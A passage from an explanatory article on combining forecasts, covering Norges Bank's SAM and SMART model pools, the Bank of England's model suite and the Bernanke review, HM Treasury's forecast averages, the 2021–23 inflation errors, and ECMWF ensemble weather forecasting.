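| 4 | 1.45 | 2.31 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For GDP, the official forecasts were much better than SAM's, mainly because of the financial crisis. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Norges Bank's staff could see that a downturn was coming and lowered their October forecast, but most of SAM's data did not yet show it. SAM's forecasts were still far too high in March 2009, but from the middle of that year the two sets of forecasts were similar. The comparison covers only eleven reports, so this one recession has a large effect on the result.

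For inflation, SAM and the official forecasts were equally accurate, so SAM had lost its earlier advantage. Jore thinks the official forecasts had improved because the staff were now using SAM. The official forecasts' errors were smaller than in the earlier study, while SAM's were about the same. This gives some support to Jore's explanation, but the two studies cover different years. Because the staff used SAM, the official forecasts were also no longer fully independent of it.

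In a longer test, Jore used the 2011 version of SAM to reconstruct forecasts back to 2004 from the data available at the time. Before the crisis, SAM and the bank forecast GDP about equally well. At the longest horizon, for example, SAM's error was 1.46 points and the bank's was 1.37. Both SAM's pooled forecasts and the bank's judgement-based forecasts missed the boom of 2006 and 2007, which the bank later attributed to immigration and to faster growth abroad than it had expected.

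The longer test also included a single monthly autoregression for inflation, one of the models inside SAM. The table shows root mean squared errors before and after spring 2008.

| Horizon | Autoregression, 2004–08 | SAM, 2004–08 | Autoregression, 2008–11 | SAM, 2008–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

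The single model, a monthly autoregression, beat the pool at every horizon in the first period. Jore explains this partly by timing. For two of the bank's three reports each year, the monthly model could use inflation figures already available for two of the three months in the first forecast quarter, while SAM's quarterly models could not. The pool also kept giving weight to less accurate models. But someone who switched to the autoregression in 2008 because of its record would then have done worse than the pool at three of the four horizons. The differences are small and probably not significant, but they give little support for picking a single model over the pool.

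### SMART

SMART has about 500 models of inflation and 600 of GDP. Like SAM, it pools within groups first, with 15 groups for inflation and 10 for GDP. Some models forecast the total directly, while others forecast its parts, such as 12 categories of consumer spending or 38 production sectors, and add them up.

SMART, as Bowe and colleagues describe it, ranks the models in each group by their root mean squared error, counting recent errors more heavily. For a quarterly model, an error loses half its influence in almost six years. SMART then keeps only the best 4 models from a group of 8, 12 from a group of 60, and 20 from a group of more than 100. It weights these models in inverse proportion to their errors. Two models with typical errors of 2 and 3 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which are closer to equal than the 0.69 and 0.31 they would get under SAM's rule for inflation.

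Dropping the poor models mattered more than how the rest were weighted. When no models were dropped, inflation forecasts for the next few quarters were substantially worse. Once the poor models were gone, equal weights did about as well as weights based on past errors. The results for GDP were similar but weaker. Basing the weights on only the latest error made the short-term inflation forecasts much worse. Stock and Watson also found that quickly changing weights did badly.

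For inflation from 2003 to 2019, the pool was the best choice overall, although some groups did slightly better at single horizons. For GDP, the factor models alone were slightly more accurate than the pool. Bowe and colleagues still prefer to combine the groups and expect the pool to improve as they add models. Their preference seems reasonable, since the factor models' lead was small and only known afterwards.

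Up to four quarters ahead, SMART was also more accurate than simple autoregressions for both variables, but the difference was statistically significant only for the first two quarters. Against SAM, in 2009–19, it was more accurate in all eight comparisons at these horizons, but only the difference for inflation one quarter ahead was significant. Against the official forecasts, in 2010–19, it was slightly better in five of the eight comparisons and tied in three, with no significant differences. This close result is unsurprising because some of SMART's models use the bank's official forecasts of other variables as inputs.

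These tests all end before the pandemic. They therefore can't show how SMART would have handled the inflation surge of 2021–23.

The bank was still using SMART in 2026. In its June Monetary Policy Report, Norges Bank (2026) cited SMART's forecast that mainland growth would pick up in the coming quarters. In *Research-based models in monetary policy decision-making*, the bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache (2026), said that the models with the best forecasting records get the most weight. She also said that machine learning, which could include more flexible weighting, had shown promising early results in the bank's models. Robstad's *A Smarter way to forecast* lists similar systems under development for the labour market, house prices and consumption.

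### What judgement adds

Norges Bank publishes the pooled forecasts. SAM's fan charts appeared on the bank's website with each interest-rate decision, and SMART's forecasts first appeared in the Monetary Policy Report in March 2023. The bank's official forecast is separate. To produce it, staff start with SMART's forecasts for the next few quarters and adjust them when they have information that the models don't include. Robstad, for example, compares SMART's food price forecast with a survey of those prices.

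The adjusted figures then go into NEMO, a large model of the Norwegian economy based on economic theory, which produces forecasts for the next three to four years. The bank publishes these forecasts with a path for its own interest rate, and the two have to be consistent, so if the bank plans to raise rates, its inflation forecast should include the effect. An average of several hundred models can't easily ensure this, because the models make different assumptions about interest rates and many don't include them. An average also doesn't give the committee a single account of why inflation is rising or what a different decision would do. The bank therefore uses SMART mainly for the near future, and as a check on NEMO further ahead.

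Judgement helped in 2008 because the staff had information that was missing from the data. The bank can sometimes add such information to its models later. During the pandemic, its economists followed card payments and text-based indicators, and Bache reports that both are now part of the modelling system.

However, judgement also introduces lasting errors. *A statistical analysis of Norges Bank's forecasts* (2022) found that most of the official projections were unbiased, but those for wages and core inflation one and two years ahead were too high. The bank would have forecast the exchange rate better with a random walk, which assumes that the latest rate will continue.

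The error for inflation then changed direction. In a review of its monetary policy, Norges Bank (2026) reports that its short-term forecasts were too low when inflation rose in 2021–23, and that it then underestimated how quickly inflation would fall. Bache thinks many years of low inflation had probably influenced both the models and the staff's judgement too much. Combining models with judgement gives less protection than it did in 2008 when both are based on the same period of low inflation.

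## The Bank of England and the UK Treasury: pooled forecasts and errors that everyone shares

Norges Bank starts its official short-term forecasts from a pool. The Bank of England built a pool of statistical models a few years earlier, but mainly to compare with its official forecasts. In 2003 the economist Adrian Pagan reviewed the Bank's models and concluded that they were well suited to analysing policy but less suited to producing alternative forecasts of inflation and growth. The Bank responded with a suite of models that forecast both without human judgement. *Forecast combination and the Bank of England's suite of statistical forecasting models* (Kapetanios, Labhard and Price, 2007) describes the suite as it stood in May 2005. The suite's combined forecast was one of many inputs for the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the UK's interest rate.

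### The suite in 2005

The suite had 13 models of GDP growth and 15 of inflation. Four, including a random walk and an autoregression, used only the past values of the variable they were forecasting. A Markov-switching model assumed that the economy moves between two regimes with different averages and volatility, and estimated the probability of being in each. A smooth-transition model let the behaviour of inflation change as it moved away from a central value. This suited a country with an inflation target, because the central bank may respond more strongly when inflation is far from the target.

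The other models used more data. Most were vector autoregressions, and one was a factor model that summarised 58 series. Four were meant to cope with abrupt shifts in the economy. Two chose their variables again every quarter. The other two, known as double-differenced models, forecast the change in growth and added it to the latest growth rate. If average growth has fallen from 3% to 1%, such a model starts from 1% and isn't pulled back towards 3%. But if average growth is still 3% and growth drops to 1% by chance in a single quarter, the model also starts from 1%, which is too low.

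Inflation needed special treatment because its average had fallen a long way since the 1970s and 1980s. The Bank's economists estimated when the average had shifted, subtracted that average from the data, forecast what was left, and added the current average back.

They couldn't estimate the combination weights by regression because they had too few past forecasts for so many models. They used equal weights and, as their preferred method, weights based on the Akaike information criterion.

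### Akaike weights

The Akaike criterion measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for complexity. Let $L_i$ be the likelihood of model $i$, which is the probability density that the fitted model gives to the data used to fit it, and let $p_i$ be its number of parameters. Then

$$\text{AIC}_i = -2\ln L_i + 2p_i$$

Lower values are better. The penalty is needed because an extra parameter never makes the fit worse, even if the parameter is useless. In large samples, the log-likelihood overstates how well a model would do on new data by about one unit per parameter, and the penalty corrects for this.

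The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\frac12(\text{AIC}_i-\text{AIC}_{\min})}}{\sum_j e^{-\frac12(\text{AIC}_j-\text{AIC}_{\min})}}$$

where $\text{AIC}_{\min}$ belongs to the best model. Suppose one model has a log-likelihood of −50 and three parameters, and another has a log-likelihood of −49 and six parameters. Their criteria are 106 and 110, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Without the penalty, the second model would get 0.73, because it fits slightly better.

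Norway's log-score weights have almost the same form as Akaike weights, but they use the densities that models gave to later outcomes, so they need no penalty for extra parameters. Akaike weights can also come close to picking one model. If two models have the same number of parameters and normally distributed errors, and one's error variance is 5% larger over 100 quarters, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08. In separate work, Kapetanios and colleagues found that weights based on out-of-sample errors did as well or better, but these were not yet part of the suite.

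### Testing the suite

The test covered the 32 quarters after the Bank gained the power to set interest rates in 1997. The table shows root mean squared errors divided by those of the autoregression, so 0.9 means errors were typically 10% smaller.

| Forecast | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 4 quarters | GDP, 8 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters | Inflation, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
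| Equal weights | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Akaike weights | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Markov-switching | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Smooth-transition | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Vector autoregression | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.63 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Double-differenced | 1.57 | 1.71 | 2.16 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.91 |

Forecasts combined with Akaike weights beat the autoregression at all twelve horizons for both variables, by up to 7% for growth and 11% for inflation. Combinations with equal weights beat it at only six horizons for growth and five for inflation. Most individual models did worse than the autoregression, which is hard to beat in calm years.

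For growth, though, picking a single model would have worked better than pooling. The smooth-transition model beat both the autoregression and the Akaike pool at every horizon. The Markov-switching model tied with the pool one quarter ahead and beat it at every other horizon. For inflation, these two models beat the pool only at the three-quarter horizon. Kapetanios and colleagues noticed that models which had recently forecast growth well tended to keep doing so, which is more encouraging for picking models than Stock and Watson's results. But they observed this over eight calm years, which does not show whether the pattern would hold through a large shift.

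Poor models made the equally weighted average less accurate. Eight quarters ahead, the double-differenced model's mean squared error for growth was 4.7 times the autoregression's. An unrelated forecast helps a large pool only if its error variance is below roughly twice that of the other members. In this calm period, leaving out all four models designed for abrupt shifts lowered the simple average's relative error nine quarters ahead from 1.07 to 0.97, but raised it one quarter ahead from 0.92 to 1.02. The smaller pool also never beat the autoregression for inflation, so dropping these models was not a clear improvement.

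There were only 21 forecasts to score at the longest horizon, three years, and neighbouring forecasts covered mostly the same events, so differences of a few per cent at that horizon may not mean much.

### A central model with a suite around it

The Bank's next forecasting system, introduced at the end of 2011, made less use of weights. *The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) describes it. Its central model, COMPASS, is based on economic theory, with households and firms that plan ahead and wages and prices that adjust slowly. A suite of other models fills gaps in COMPASS and provides cross-checks. According to slides by Monti, in *The Bank of England's forecasting platform*, judgement ultimately determines the forecast.

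This differs from pooling. Suppose COMPASS forecasts inflation of 2%, and a model with a detailed energy sector forecasts 3%. An equally weighted pool would give 2.5%. The Bank's staff would instead ask why the models differ. If the full percentage-point difference comes from energy costs that COMPASS leaves out, they may add all of it and forecast 3%. If it comes from a doubtful assumption in the energy model, they may stay at 2%. In Granger's terms, they are trying to combine information rather than forecasts, which is better when they can trace the disagreement to its source. But nobody can calculate afterwards how much weight each model had, so it is hard to learn from the errors which models deserve more weight.

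In July 2023, after inflation had risen far above the Bank's forecasts, its governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that COMPASS was by then the central model mostly in name. The staff no longer used it to work out the effects of interest rates, and mainly used it to add up the results of other models and judgements consistently. They built each new forecast by adjusting the previous one, so old judgements could accumulate. They also had to copy many results between models by hand.

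Since February 2025, the Bank has used a revised version of COMPASS that includes imported energy. *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model* (2025) describes this version. Statistical models now supply the forecasts for roughly the first two quarters, and COMPASS and the suite cover the rest of the three years.

### The Treasury's average of other people's forecasts

Every month, HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, publishes a pool of forecasts from independent forecasters such as banks, consultancies and research institutes in *Forecasts for the UK Economy* (2026). The Treasury chooses which forecasters to include, reviews the list, and invites other institutions to contribute. It warns that the comparison provides no new information on the Treasury's own views. The government's official forecasts come from a separate body, the Office for Budget Responsibility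 (OBR).

The published average is a simple mean of forecasts made in the last three months, excluding those that use a non-standard definition. In July 2026 it covered 14 institutions with new forecasts, 9 with forecasts from June and 2 with forecasts from May. All 25 counted equally, so the average can be slow to reflect news. If news at the start of July had led all 25 institutions to expect inflation to be 1 percentage point higher, but only the 14 with new forecasts had revised their figures, the average would have risen by 0.56 points. The Treasury therefore also publishes the average of the new forecasts alone.

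In some other countries, including New Zealand and Australia, the treasury produces the government's official economic forecasts, using its own models and staff judgement. Such a treasury could pool its models, as Norges Bank does, whether or not it also published an average of outside forecasts. The British comparison is useful in a different way, because it lets anyone check an official forecast against a range of independent ones.

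That range can be a poor guide to how wrong all the forecasts may be. In November 2025, HM Treasury's *Forecasts for the UK Economy* (2025) gave an average forecast of 2.3% for inflation in the last quarter of 2026, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.8% to 3.0%. By August 2026 the average had risen to 3.3%, above the highest forecast from nine months earlier.

If inflation turns out to be 3.3%, every November forecast will have been too low, and their average will have missed by 1 point, for a squared error of 1. The forecasts were all between 1.8 and 3.0%, so their average squared distance from their mean can't be more than 0.36, the square of half the range. By the averaging formula, the individual forecasts' squared errors would then average at most 1.36, so pooling would have removed at most about a quarter of the squared error. It would probably have removed much less, because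 reaching that limit would require half the forecasters to have said 1.8% and the other half 3.0%.

### The inflation surge of 2021–23

The inflation surge tested a similar average more severely. The firm Consensus Economics publishes the mean forecast of a large panel, which Bernanke compared with the Bank's forecasts. The table shows root mean squared errors for UK inflation, in percentage points.

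| Period | Bank, one quarter ahead | Consensus, one quarter ahead | Bank, one year ahead | Consensus, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 4.60 | 4.67 |

The one-year-ahead errors of both the Bank and the Consensus, an average of many forecasters, became about seven times as large as in 2015–19, and the Consensus was no more accurate than the Bank alone. The correlation between their errors was 0.97 from 2015 to 2023.

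With a correlation that high, averaging cancels almost none of the error. An equal-weight average of the Bank and Consensus forecasts would have had an error of about 4.60 in the last period, the same as the Bank's own. Averaging an unlimited number of equally accurate forecasts, all with errors correlated at 0.97, would have reduced the root mean squared error by only 1.5%. These figures are rough because they apply a correlation for the whole period to its worst part. The Consensus is also an average itself, so much of its members' individual error had already cancelled out. The errors of two individual forecasters would probably have been less correlated.

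Forecasters abroad made similar mistakes. The one-year-ahead errors of five other central banks in the same period ranged from 3.07 points in Canada to 5.01 in Sweden, with Norway at 3.63. These banks were forecasting different inflation rates, so the ranking is weak evidence of which bank had the best method. Natural gas, for example, became much more expensive in Europe than in North America.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines where the errors came from. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4% at the end of that year and then fall back towards its 2% target. Inflation instead reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank's staff put actual energy prices into their model and found that they accounted for about 4 of those points. Higher prices for imported goods explained almost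 1 more on the usual assumptions, and perhaps another 2 because firms passed on their costs faster and more fully than usual.

Many forecasters were bound to make the same energy error. At the time, the Bank assumed gas prices would stay near their latest level. The path it used in August 2021 was 77% below the actual price by the third quarter of 2022. Some forecasters instead use futures prices, which traders agree for later delivery. But financial markets generally did not predict the rise either, as Bernanke notes, so averaging the two kinds of forecast would still have left a large energy error.

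Using different kinds of models didn't help much either. For 2022–25, two-year-ahead inflation forecasts from the Bank and from a simple autoregression, which contains no energy prices and no economic theory, were both 3.9 points too low on average. The Bank did better one year ahead, with a bias of 1.9 points compared with 3.3 for the autoregression. This suggests that staff used some early information that the autoregression lacked, though most of the surge still surprised them.

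Averaging forecasts helps more when their errors run in opposite directions, as GDP forecasts from the same two sources show. In 2020 the Bank expected a faster recovery from the pandemic than outside forecasters did, because they had made different guesses about when the economy would reopen. For one quarter of 2021, the Bank's one-year-ahead forecast of annual growth was about 10 percentage points too high and the Consensus was about 10 points too low, so the average of the two would have been almost exactly right. Averaging would have helped less with inflation, because nearly everyone had made the same guess.

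### Errors that a different model might have avoided

Forecasters can share an error because none of them foresees an event such as an invasion, or because they all make the same assumption, which is easier to fix. David Hendry, whose work with Clements linked pooling to abrupt shifts, and John Muellbauer argue in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* that shared assumptions were a serious problem at the Bank. Most economic models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run average, so if that average has shifted, they keep missing in the same direction. The Bank's COMPASS model assumed that people always expected inflation to return to 2% in the long run.

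Suppose a model assumes that inflation moves halfway back to 2% each year. If inflation stays at 4%, the model will forecast 3% every year and be 1 point too low. The pooled forecast from ten similar models will also be about 1 point too low, while a forecaster who repeated the latest figure would be right. But if inflation jumps to 10% and then falls to 4%, repeating the latest figure gives an error of 6 points, while the model forecasts 6% and misses by only 2.

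This is the same trade-off as in the 2005 suite, where the double-differenced models adapted quickly to shifts but did badly in calm years. Hendry and Muellbauer show that the benefit of adapting can be large when a shift lasts. The OBR overestimated UK productivity growth for about a decade after the financial crisis, and a version of a similar model that adjusted to the shift would have had a root mean squared error 75% lower. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the Bank's evaluation, cites a 2025 study by Castle and colleagues with a similar result for inflation. The study's method adjusts the next forecasts for changes in trend in the latest forecast errors, and it could have been more accurate than the Bank's forecasts after the pandemic.

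Such methods react to a shift after it begins, so they could not have predicted the gas prices of 2022 in August 2021. They are more relevant to what followed, when energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed but inflation stayed higher than it expected. The Bank's forecasts since August 2021 underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth by nearly 3. Errors in its assumptions about energy and other outside factors explain little of this. The Bank thinks that workers sought higher pay because prices had risen, and that firms then raised prices again to cover it. In one model that includes this feedback, it accounts for almost 1 point of inflation in late 2023. The Bank's policymakers reduced the errors by adjusting their forecasts for the feedback, but they did not adjust enough.

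### What Bernanke recommended

Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank for its forecast errors, since outside forecasters and other central banks had done about as badly. He was much more critical of its software, some of which was out of date, and of its models, which staff were too busy with the next forecast to maintain properly.

His twelve recommendations include replacing or thoroughly rebuilding COMPASS, modelling energy, housing and finance in more detail, and no longer assuming that long-run inflation expectations stay at the target. He also wanted staff to examine large errors regularly, since small adjustments to the previous forecast can hide changes in the economy.

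He recommended that the Bank regularly publish alternative scenarios next to its main forecast, such as what would happen if energy prices rose or if wages responded more strongly to inflation. He did not propose a weighted pool. When everyone shares an error, scenarios seem more useful than another average. If futures prices imply inflation of 3% and a gas shortage would mean 9%, policymakers can prepare for 9% without believing it is the most likely outcome. A pool that gave the shortage a weight of 10% would forecast 3.6%, which matches neither case. A density forecast could include both possibilities, but only if someone had thought of the shortage and given it a reasonable probability.

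Bernanke also recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, partly because they conveyed little that simpler methods couldn't. Hendry and Muellbauer disagree, because they think fan charts can be informative if the underlying model is sound. They also think scenarios from a bad model are "worse than useless".

The Bank accepted the review. Its published forecast used to represent the Committee's best collective judgement. Now it is a baseline that most members consider reasonable, and the Bank gives scenarios a larger role than before.

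### What the 2026 evaluation measured

The Bank's January 2026 evaluation was a response to Bernanke's request for regular study of forecast errors. It compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of statistical models that had only the data available at the time, and with the average from the Bank's survey of outside forecasters. The table shows each alternative's root mean squared error divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. The Bayesian model is a vector autoregression with 20 variables. Neither it nor COMPASS forecasts unemployment directly.

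| Alternative | Inflation, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Inflation, 3 years | Unemployment, 1 year | Unemployment, 2 years | Unemployment, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Bayesian model | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| COMPASS alone | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| Average of outsiders | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Over ten years, the Bank's forecasts were as accurate as the outsiders' average for GDP and at least as accurate for the other variable. This is weaker evidence against pooling than it seems, because the Bank, though a single forecaster, already draws on many models and sources, including the survey of outsiders. The outsiders can also read the Bank's forecasts before making their own, which probably makes the two more alike.

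COMPASS without any judgement had slightly smaller inflation errors than the published forecasts two and three years ahead. But this version used an improved treatment of energy that the Bank's economists designed after they had seen the surge, so they could not have picked it in 2021. COMPASS and the Bayesian model also had the advantage of starting from the staff's own short-term forecasts.

The evaluation found clearer weaknesses in the Bank's labour market forecasts. For unemployment one year ahead, the autoregression's error was 20% smaller than the Bank's, and for the current quarter it was 70% smaller. The Bank blames this partly on the pandemic scheme that paid the wages of workers who had been sent home. By convention, the Bank assumes that the government will do only what it has announced, so in February 2021 it had to assume that the scheme would end on time. People widely expected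 the government to extend the scheme, and it did so soon afterwards. Outside forecasters were free to allow for an extension, which gave their average forecast some advantage. But the Bank had overestimated unemployment in other years too.

The staff also tested whether the Bank could have improved its forecasts with information it already had. The inflation forecasts mostly passed these tests, but those for GDP, wages and unemployment failed several. The staff did not test a weighted pool of the three models, so the evaluation does not show whether one would have beaten the Bank's mixture of models and judgement. The earlier formula suggests that pooling would have improved the inflation forecasts little during the surge, since the models' forecasts were nearly all too low, but it might have helped more in quieter years.

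### Haldane's comparison with the weather

In January 2017, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, called the failure to foresee the 2008 financial crisis a "Michael Fish moment" for economics. Fish, a BBC weather forecaster, reassured viewers about a reported hurricane in October 1987, hours before one of the worst storms in southern England for centuries. Haldane pointed out that meteorologists had since used better data and models to become much more accurate, and hoped that economists could do the same.

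David Miles, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, objected in the *Financial Times* that the failure to predict the crisis did not show that economics was in crisis. Economic theory gives good reasons to think the timing of such events is very hard to predict. If investors knew that share prices would collapse next month, they would sell now, and the collapse would come early.

Unlike a storm, the economy can change when people react to a forecast of it, and the Bank itself is one of those who react. In its August 2021 forecast, the Bank assumed, as financial markets did, that its interest rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points. The Committee then raised it by 5.15 percentage points. Hendry and Muellbauer add that a correct warning may look wrong afterwards because policymakers acted on it and prevented the problem.

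The atmosphere also follows the same physical laws every year, while economic relationships change. Hendry and Muellbauer calculate that energy's role in the UK economy was about 50% greater in 1973 than in the 2020s, and that wages in 1973 kept up with prices almost completely. In 2023, wages made up for only about 60% of inflation. A model fitted to data from the 1970s would therefore have overestimated the effect of the later energy shock. Economists also have far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. A weather centre can check its forecasts every day at thousands of places, but ten years of UK data contain only 40 quarterly GDP figures.

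Haldane's comparison works better for starting conditions, because economists, like meteorologists, have to forecast from an imperfect picture of the present. Bank staff calculated the root mean squared error of the Bank's forecasts since August 2021 for annual GDP growth in the current quarter. It was 0.5 percentage points against the first official figures and 1.4 points against later, revised figures. Much of the apparent error came from not knowing how fast the economy had already been growing.

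## The European weather centre: one model run many times

Meteorologists also forecast from imperfect knowledge of current conditions, but they can measure how much this matters by rerunning their model from slightly different starting conditions and comparing the results. ECMWF has issued such forecasts since 1992. Its ensemble is a good test of how much averaging can help when every member comes from the same model.

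### Why one forecast is not enough

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations with no random element. Tiny differences in the starting values grew until two solutions no longer resembled each other. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and the atmosphere behaves like one.

Leutbecher and Palmer (2007), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, show how fast errors in the starting state grow in ECMWF's model. They compared pairs of forecasts for the same moment, one started 12 hours after the other, in 180 cases from the winter of 2005–06. At first the differences doubled about every two days. After about 20 days they had almost stopped growing, because by then the two forecasts were nearly as different as the weather on two winter days picked at random.

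If an error of 0.1 degrees doubles every two days, it reaches 3.2 degrees after ten days. Halving the initial error delays this by two days, so even much better observations add only a few days to a useful forecast. In 1969 Lorenz put the limit for useful forecasts of daily weather at about two weeks.

Palmer points out in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* that this limit is an average. In a chaotic system, how fast errors grow depends on the system's current state. A forecast may stay accurate for a week or fail within a day, as it did before the storm of October 1987. In the 1980s many researchers hoped to predict how accurate each forecast would be. Palmer thought this would be of limited use, because a warning that the forecast of a fairly calm day might be badly wrong would not have told anyone to expect hurricane-force gusts.

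### From Epstein's equations to the first ensembles

In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), Edward Epstein had proposed forecasting probabilities directly. His method treats the laws of the atmosphere as deterministic but describes the starting state by a probability distribution. It then calculates how the mean, variance and covariance of the model's variables change over time (Lewis, *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, 2014).

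The difficulty is the number of covariances. A model with $N$ variables has $N(N-1)/2$ covariances, one for each pair of variables. That is 3 for Lorenz's equations but about 500 billion for a model with a million variables. The weather models of 2007 had between one million and a hundred million variables.

In 1974 Cecil Leith examined an approximation that needed less computing, in which forecasters would draw a few starting states at random from the plausible ones and run the ordinary model from each. Anthony Hollingsworth tried this at ECMWF in 1979, making random changes to the starting state about as large as the errors in it. According to *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013), the changes died away when they should have grown. They resembled fine-grained noise much more than weather systems, so the model's built-in smoothing removed them.

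US researchers tried mixing the latest forecast with older ones, started up to two days earlier. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) reports that this worked reasonably well for forecasts more than about a week ahead, but that the oldest forecasts in the mix were too out of date for shorter ranges. The Met Office used a similar method for its monthly forecasts from November 1985, with seven runs started 12 hours apart. Palmer, who worked on the Met Office system, believes it produced the first real-time probability forecast from an ensemble of numerical weather models.

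When Palmer and others proposed an ensemble for ECMWF's main forecasts, up to ten days ahead, some colleagues objected that the computing time should go into making the single forecast as accurate as possible. Halving the distance between a model's grid points makes a run take roughly eight times as much computing time, so 33 coarse runs take about as much as four runs at half the spacing. Palmer answered that no improvement to the model would prevent failures on the days when errors grow explosively.

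ECMWF began running its ensemble in late 1992, three times a week with 33 members. ECMWF gives the grid spacing as about 210 km, though Buizza and Richardson put it at about 320 km. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) introduced an ensemble at about the same time, and Canada followed in 1995.

### Making the members differ

ECMWF solved Hollingsworth's problem with singular vectors, the small changes to the starting state that grow fastest over a fixed period. This period was 36 hours at first and later 48. If a matrix $A$ turns a small initial change $x$ into $Ax$ by the end of the period, the squared size of the result is $x'A'Ax$, so the fastest-growing changes are the leading eigenvectors of $A'A$.

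Such changes can grow even when every natural pattern in the system is fading. The table shows two patterns of wind change that cover the same two regions and look similar. The first fades by a tenth and the second by nine tenths.

| Change in wind | Region A, start | Region B, start | Region A, later | Region B, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Second pattern | 9.8 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
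| First minus second | 0.2 | −2 | 8.02 | −0.2 |

At first the two patterns nearly cancel, so their difference is small. Once the second has faded, most of the first remains, and the difference is about four times as large. In the atmosphere, singular vectors typically start at small scales, where observations give the least information about the true state, and grow into disturbances the size of weather systems.

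However, the fastest-growing changes are not a representative sample of all possible errors. The first search covered the whole globe and found changes mainly in the southern hemisphere, so the members were too similar in the northern hemisphere. ECMWF corrected this in February 1993 and later added separate searches for the southern hemisphere and for areas with tropical storms.

NCEP used a method called breeding, which runs the model with and without a small random change, shrinks the difference back to its original size, and repeats the process until the changes that grow dominate. Breeding is simpler than using singular vectors, which require a second, linearised version of the model that runs backwards. No other operational centre had such a version at the time. Palmer objected that new observations correct large-scale errors much better than small-scale ones, whereas breeding shrinks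 both equally.

In a 2017 comparison that Palmer reproduces, the ECMWF members differed from their mean by about as much as the mean differed from the actual weather, while the members of the NCEP and Met Office ensembles were too similar to one another. When ECMWF removed the singular vectors from its own ensemble, its members became too similar as well. This test is better evidence that singular vectors help keep the members from being too similar than the comparison between centres, whose systems differed in many other ways.

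Since 2010 ECMWF has also used an ensemble of data assimilations. Data assimilation estimates the present state of the atmosphere by blending new observations with a recent short forecast. ECMWF repeats it many times, each time with slightly altered observations, and the differences between the results show where the estimate is uncertain. Adding these differences to the forecast ensemble improved it most in the first few days and in the tropics.

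The model itself is another source of error. Individual clouds are smaller than its grid boxes, so it uses formulas to estimate their combined effect, as well as the effects of turbulence and radiation. In 1998 ECMWF began multiplying the total effect of these formulas by random factors. If they warm a grid box by 1 degree, one member might use 1.2 degrees and another 0.8. Palmer and a colleague, Martin Miller, preferred this to changing the formulas one by one, which could upset the balance between the processes. A later version improved probability forecasts in the tropics by the equivalent of about four days.

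In November 2024 ECMWF replaced this scheme with one that makes random changes inside the formulas for the separate processes. The upgrade brought the largest improvement in the ensemble's upper-air scores since 2011, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. The upgrade also changed how the model uses temperature measurements, so the new scheme may account for only part of the improvement.

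### What averaging the members gains

Suppose that these methods work perfectly. The $M$ members and the actual weather are then independent draws from the same distribution, with a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $s^2$. Write $\bar x$ for the mean of the members and $y$ for the outcome. The error of the ensemble mean has two parts:

$$\bar x - y = (\bar x - \mu) - (y - \mu)$$

The parts are independent, so their variances add. The average of $M$ draws has a variance of $s^2/M$ and the outcome has a variance of $s^2$, which gives Leith's result:

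$$\text{mean squared error of the ensemble mean} = s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

A single member has a mean squared error of $2s^2$. Half of this comes from the member's departure from $\mu$ and half from the weather's. Averaging the members removes only the first half.

| Members | Mean squared error | Relative to one member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 $s^2$ | 100% |
| 2 | 1.50 $s^2$ | 75% |
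| 5 | 1.20 $s^2$ | 60% |
| 10 | 1.10 $s^2$ | 55% |
| 50 | 1.02 $s^2$ | 51% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 $s^2$ | 50% |

Buizza (2018), in *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*, cites Leith for the rule that a good ensemble mean needs about ten members. Ten members achieve nine tenths of the possible reduction in mean squared error. Even an unlimited number can reduce root mean squared error by at most 29% compared with a single member.

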